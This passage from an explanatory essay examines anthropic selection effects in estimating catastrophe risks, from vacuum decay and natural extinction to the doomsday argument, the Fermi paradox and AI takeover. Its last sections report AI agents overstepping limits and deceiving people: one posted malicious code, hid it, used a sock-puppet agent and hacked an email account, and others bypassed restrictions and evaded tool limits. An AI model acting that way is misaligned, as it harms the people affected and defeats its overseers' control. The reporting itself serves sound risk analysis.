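Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether a selection effect could have made these bounds too low. A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science before it can date its own fossils, so any species that makes the calculation would have a long past. They recalculated the likelihood conditional on humans surviving long enough to become observers, using four models of how long that takes.

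In the simplest model, observers arise through a single step that has the same chance of happening every year. Even if that step is extremely unlikely, the bound of 1 in 14,000 changes only by a factor of about 1.2, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 by less than 2. This is because the few species that become observers despite a high extinction rate must do so early. For instance, if species typically last 1,000 years and the step typically takes a million, those that become observers do so after about 1,000 years on average, and would not have already survived for 200,000 years.

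The bias becomes severe only if observers almost never arise early. In the extreme model, observers always take a fixed time to arise, and if that time is 200,000 years, our having survived that long is no evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humans would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who allows for that much luck should also allow that some species might develop science unusually fast. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to vary.

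They also checked the bounds against other species, whose extinctions humans can observe. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. Species in the human lineage typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both figures imply annual extinction rates well below the bound of 1 in 87,000, and they would be hard to explain if humans had survived only by extraordinary luck.

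Thomas thinks the original bounds needed no correction. The adjusted likelihood takes it as given that humans became observers, but species with a high extinction rate rarely survive long enough to do so, so this fact is already evidence for a low rate. We know that humans have lasted 200,000 years and became observers within that time. The likelihood of both is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species which lasts that long has become an observer by then. Since that chance does not depend on μ, the bounds do not change, even if observers always take exactly 200,000 years to develop. Thomas adds that people learned about this long development from fossils and archaeology, and can use it as evidence like any other finding.

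His reply seems stronger here than for vacuum decay, because the rate of natural extinction presumably differs from planet to planet.

### What the dispute changes in practice

The choice between these methods makes little difference to the estimates. At the 5% threshold, the chance of vacuum decay in the next century is at most about 4 in 100 million by Tegmark and Bostrom's method and 2 in 100 million by Thomas's. For natural extinction, the correction is less than a factor of two unless observers almost never arise early. The choice matters a great deal only to someone who uses the narrow reference class and relies on survival alone, without other evidence such as when the Earth formed or what happened to other species.

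Other uncertainties about colliders are much larger. Tegmark and Bostrom combined their limit of one disaster per billion years with an estimate that natural collisions would cause disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. This gave an annual accelerator risk below 10^−12, which they called reassuringly small. Kent replied that on the most cautious assumptions the ratio was only 10, which would raise the limit on accelerator risk a hundredfold. He doubted that even 10^−12 was reassuring for a disaster that would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations.

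There is also the chance that a safety argument is simply wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability of a disaster as

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument. Suppose experts put a risk at one in a billion, their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure.

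Ord and colleagues give a real example, an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York that ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety report had ignored a selection effect. If Thomas is right, the mistake was Tegmark and Bostrom's correction rather than the report's omission. Either way, the example shows how easily experts can go wrong on such questions.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, since one may hold if another fails. For vacuum decay, particle theory can supply an argument that does not depend on our having survived. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) reports calculations for the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass. It finds that a proposed mechanism by which high-energy collisions might make decay much more likely does not operate. The paper concludes that even the most energetic cosmic-ray collisions are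 safe, although probably vastly more of them have occurred near the sources of cosmic rays than physicists usually assume.

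## Risks with no past record, including AI

Physicists can try to put a limit on the natural rate of vacuum decay, but nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI) have no natural rate. Ćirković left such man-made hazards out of his account of the bias. AI also has no record of past catastrophes for the anthropic shadow to distort. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues listed AI among the man-made risks to human existence, but they concentrated on natural risks and did not model AI.

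The rest of Ćirković's chapter covers three arguments that don't rely on a record of past disasters. They are based on the number of people born so far, the absence of visible aliens, and the possibility that future computers will simulate people like us.

### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter originated the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. Imagine two urns that look alike. One contains ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each carry numbers from 1 upwards. Someone draws a ball at random from the left urn and gets number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if the left urn is the small one, and one in a million if it is the large one. If both were equally probable beforehand, the probability that it is the small one is now

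0.1 / (0.1 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.99999

Carter and Leslie reason about people in the same way, with order of birth as the number on the ball. Ćirković gives a person alive today a rank of about 60 billion. He compares a future in which humanity dies out after about 100 billion people with one in which it spreads through the Galaxy and totals 10^18 people. A rank of 60 billion is ten million times as likely in the short future as in the long one. So someone who gave the short future one chance in a million before considering their rank should then consider it about 91% likely.

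The step from balls to people relies on SSA, with everyone who will ever live as the reference class. Ćirković judged the doomsday argument inconclusive. He followed Bostrom, who refined SSA to apply to moments in an observer's life instead of whole observers, so that a person may use different reference classes at different times. People can then reject the assumptions the argument needs, and Ćirković thought they arguably should, because their consequences are so counterintuitive.

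Andreas Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, is not convinced by objections to the reference class, since all reasoning from frequencies requires one. He thinks SIA points to a better reply. Under SIA, a future with ten million times as many people is initially ten million times as probable, which exactly cancels the shift from learning one's birth rank. Mogensen takes from this the simpler point that people who know where and when they live already know that exactly one observer occupies that place and time, whichever future is real. Learning their birth rank then gives them no further evidence about how many people will come later. This seems the best answer to the argument, and it resembles Thomas's reasoning about Jack and Jill.

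Mogensen also has a variant that he thinks survives this reply. In it, humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be safe for a very long time if it gets through, so people alive now can affect the long-run future more than anyone who comes later. In his example, 10 billion people live during the dangerous period. They make up 10% of everyone who ever lives if humanity dies out soon, but only 0.01% if 100 trillion people live in all. If it is very unlikely in advance that we are among the most important 0.01%, early extinction becomes much more probable. Someone who was 95% confident of the long future should lower that confidence to about 2%. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by doubting that we can affect the distant future so much.

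Even if one of these versions worked, it would not help anyone decide which danger to prepare for, because it would multiply the probabilities of all extinctions that come equally early by the same factor, whether the cause is an asteroid or AI.

### Fermi's paradox and the Great Filter

Fermi's paradox is the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in a galaxy that seems old and large enough for many civilisations. According to Ćirković's chapter, one civilisation could colonise the Galaxy in an estimated 1 million to 100 million years, and the average Earth-like planet is older than Earth by much more than that. The economist Robin Hanson inferred that at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable, and he called this step the Great Filter. Humanity may have already passed it, for example at the origin of life, or it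 may lie ahead, perhaps because almost every civilisation destroys itself once it reaches a certain level of technology.

Ćirković lists discoveries that have made the paradox worse, including hundreds of planets around other stars, microbes that thrive in extreme conditions and signs that life began early on Earth. These are unwelcome if Hanson is right, because the easier the early steps are, the more likely it is that the hard step is still to come.

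The argument's main weakness is that an empty sky doesn't show where the filter is. A filter in our future would have to stop practically every civilisation, on millions of planets and over billions of years, since a single exception could fill the Galaxy. Ćirković noted that explanations based on catastrophes usually fail this test. He was more hopeful about one in which gamma-ray bursts repeatedly set life back across the whole Galaxy but became rarer with time. Many civilisations would then only now be getting started, and humanity's prospects would be quite bright.

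AI appears in the chapter as part of the "deadly probes" scenario, which Ćirković took from the scientist and novelist David Brin. An early civilisation releases self-replicating probes that destroy other civilisations, either because they were programmed to or because they mutated. One such release could silence the whole Galaxy, so the scenario passes the test that ordinary self-destruction fails. Ćirković found it particularly disturbing because it requires technologies that optimists hope humanity will have, such as AI, self-replicating machines and advanced spaceflight. But he regretted that nobody had modelled it numerically, and there is no direct evidence for it. He thought discovering a large alien engineering project would be strong evidence against it.

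The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is also poor evidence that AI usually destroys the civilisations that build it. An AI that killed its makers and then spread through space would be about as visible as they would have been. Destruction by AI would explain the lack of signs only if such systems tended to remain on their home planets or to hide.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument begins with the idea that an advanced civilisation might simulate its ancestors in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. If many civilisations did this, simulated people could far outnumber everyone else, and we would probably be among them. Bostrom therefore concluded that either humanity is almost certain never to become able to run such simulations, or almost no civilisation able to run them runs many, or we are living in a simulation.

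Bostrom argued that we may be living in a simulation, and Ćirković saw a risk in this because whoever runs a simulation can shut it down. For example, computers give off heat as they process information, so simulating a whole society might take so much energy that the simulation would need a fixed energy limit. The simulation would end when it reached the limit, and the people inside could make that happen sooner by making their world more complex. Ćirković wrote that until someone refutes Bostrom's argument, it would be intellectually dishonest to leave shutdown off the list of ways humanity could end.

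That is a fair reason to list the risk, but it gives no way to estimate it. People inside a simulation would not know the budget or motives of those outside, or even whether the outside world had the same physics. Ćirković admits that we can know little about this, and he picked energy use because it was easy to illustrate.

### Five safe years

AI has caused no global catastrophe so far, but such a short record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people have had powerful AI for five years, and that the rate of catastrophe has been a constant λ per year. The chance of five safe years is e^(−5λ), which falls to 5% when λ is ln(20)/5, or about 0.6 a year. So at 95% confidence, five safe years exclude only rates above about 0.6 a year, which is equivalent to a 45% chance of catastrophe in any one year. Excluding an annual chance of 10% would take 29 safe years, and excluding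 1% would take about 300.

This calculation counts all five years as evidence, as Thomas would. Someone who thinks that survival is no evidence would discard the limit, but the record is so short that the dispute about the anthropic shadow hardly matters here.

The limit is weaker still because the AI systems of five years ago could do far less than today's. If the rate of catastrophe had doubled every year, the same five safe years would rule out only a risk above about 95% for the coming year.

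Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, makes a similar point about natural hazards. He starts from a formula that engineers and statisticians have proposed for failures that have never happened. After n periods without a failure, it puts the chance of one in each period at

P = 1/(3n)

For 200,000 years of human survival, this formula gives an extinction risk of about 2 in a million per year. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper, it gives about 4 in 1,000 per year. According to Baum, this kind of reasoning has helped persuade several researchers that natural risks are much smaller than man-made ones. But the formula gives a high figure for anything new. Five years of AI would give a risk of 1 in 15 per year, whatever the systems could do.

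Baum's main objection is that the formula requires a constant risk. Asteroids probably arrive about as often as they used to, but people now depend on worldwide trade and infrastructure. A solar storm that would have harmed nobody 100,000 years ago could now cut off electricity to millions. Baum is concerned with the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its modern global form is much younger, so most of human history is little guide to how well it would withstand a catastrophe. His objection is weaker against the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set on the risk of extinction, since billions of people on every inhabited continent are presumably harder to wipe out than a small early population. The hazard from AI, however, is itself new and still changing.

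### The anthropic shadow applied to AI

Some writers have still used the anthropic shadow in arguments about AI. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post from the blog Cold Button Issues, replies to Ryan Briggs. Briggs had pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world, or its upheaval by superhuman beings, and that as far as we know they have always been wrong. The post answers that nobody would be here to notice if such a prediction had come true: "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

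A commenter named Toby objected with an example much like Thomas's coin and dog, but replaced the dog's bark with a blue tile that may turn red after heads. Another commenter replied that a person can see a red tile but cannot observe their own extinction. Toby accepted the difference but could not see why it should change the answer.

If Toby is right, the failed predictions are real evidence. If a hundred predictions had each had a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that all would fail would have been only about 0.6%, so the preachers were probably poor at predicting. But this is evidence about how those people made predictions, and it bears on AI only if people who worry about AI reason in the same way. In the comments, Briggs said his main claim had been that fears about AI closely match messianic prophecies in a modern secular form, which he considered at minimum "an exceptional coincidence".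 The anthropic shadow doesn't address that claim. A specific account of how AI could cause a disaster might, and the post mentions this reply before setting it aside for the anthropic one.

In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), the blogger akarlin assumes, only for the sake of argument, that the shadow extends into the future. The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Worlds that survive AGI will hold vastly more observers than those that don't, and may remember or simulate their own past, so akarlin infers that we are more likely to be in one that survives. If AGI is also near, dangerous and hard to align with human goals, something will probably have to delay it. akarlin therefore suggests that a catastrophe short of extinction could set AGI back by years or decades, and could come before the early 2030s.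 This might be an AI-linked bioterrorist attack that leads to a global taboo, or a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. akarlin also gives ordinary reasons to fear such a war, including China's growing naval strength.

A commenter called Ape in the coat described this as belief in "literal magic" and wrote that nobody would take the idea seriously if it credited humanity's protection to a psychic power of the soul. Another commenter, avturchin, pointed to a geologist's claim that the Earth came close to freezing over four times and close to a runaway greenhouse four times, and escaped each time. But avturchin also thought a five-year delay would be far too short, because civilisation would have to stay near its present level for about 1,000 years to produce enough observers to outweigh everyone who lived before the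 war.

Ape in the coat is right about the future. Selection can help explain why we find narrow escapes in our planet's past, but it doesn't make the next escape more likely. Imagine 100 worlds that are identical until 2025, and suppose AI later destroys 90 of them. Someone living in 2025 has a 90% chance of being in one of those 90, however many people later live in the other ten, because those later people are not living in 2025. Akarlin's prediction works only if the surviving worlds contain many extra copies of our time, as simulations or memories, and it then depends on the same guesses about future civilisations as the simulation argument. Even then, humanity might survive without a war because AI turned out to be easier to control than akarlin assumes.

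### What estimates of AI risk rest on

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) explains that he means a takeover in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and nobody can stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but a takeover could leave survivors, and selection effects could not hide a takeover of that kind from us.

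Christiano argues that developers train AI systems by rewarding high scores, which is not the same as rewarding them for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the scoring. His example, in Field's account, came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and backed its request, and hacked a maintainer's email. This is direct evidence that training had not prevented deception, though it does not give a probability of takeover.

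About a week after the lecture, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year unless the industry slows down. He changed his mind partly because of evidence of AI capability, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

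The past record can hardly test such a figure. The probability of five safe years is 59% if the annual risk is 10%, and 95% if it is 1%. Five safe years therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.6 to 1, even if we assume, unrealistically, that the risk was the same each year. Estimates therefore rely on expert judgement, which some experts admit is rough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI will take over at 10% to 20%, but called this a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

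Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) explain in *Extinction Risks from AI* why better evidence is hard to get. Nobody should test directly whether AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it would not, and even indirect experiments typically require building powerful AI. This lack of a safe experiment is a separate problem from the lack of survivors to observe an extinction. Theory is safer, but a useful model would need an environment that the AI can take apart, outcomes that represent human extinction, and ways for the AI to get round restrictions. Such a model might be extremely hard to analyse rigorously. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the danger is real, but warn that current scientific methods might not be able to detect it. They also allow that researchers could break the problem into smaller questions and study those separately.

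A smaller question is how often AI systems already do things their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

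People survive incidents like these and can count them, so the count has no anthropic bias. But it does depend on how hard a company looks, since the company can report only the cases it finds. For asteroids, Ćirković and colleagues suggested reducing the bias in the crater record by extrapolating from smaller impacts and comparing the result with other bodies in the solar system. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance of an AI takeover from the number of small incidents, such as wrongly submitted forms.
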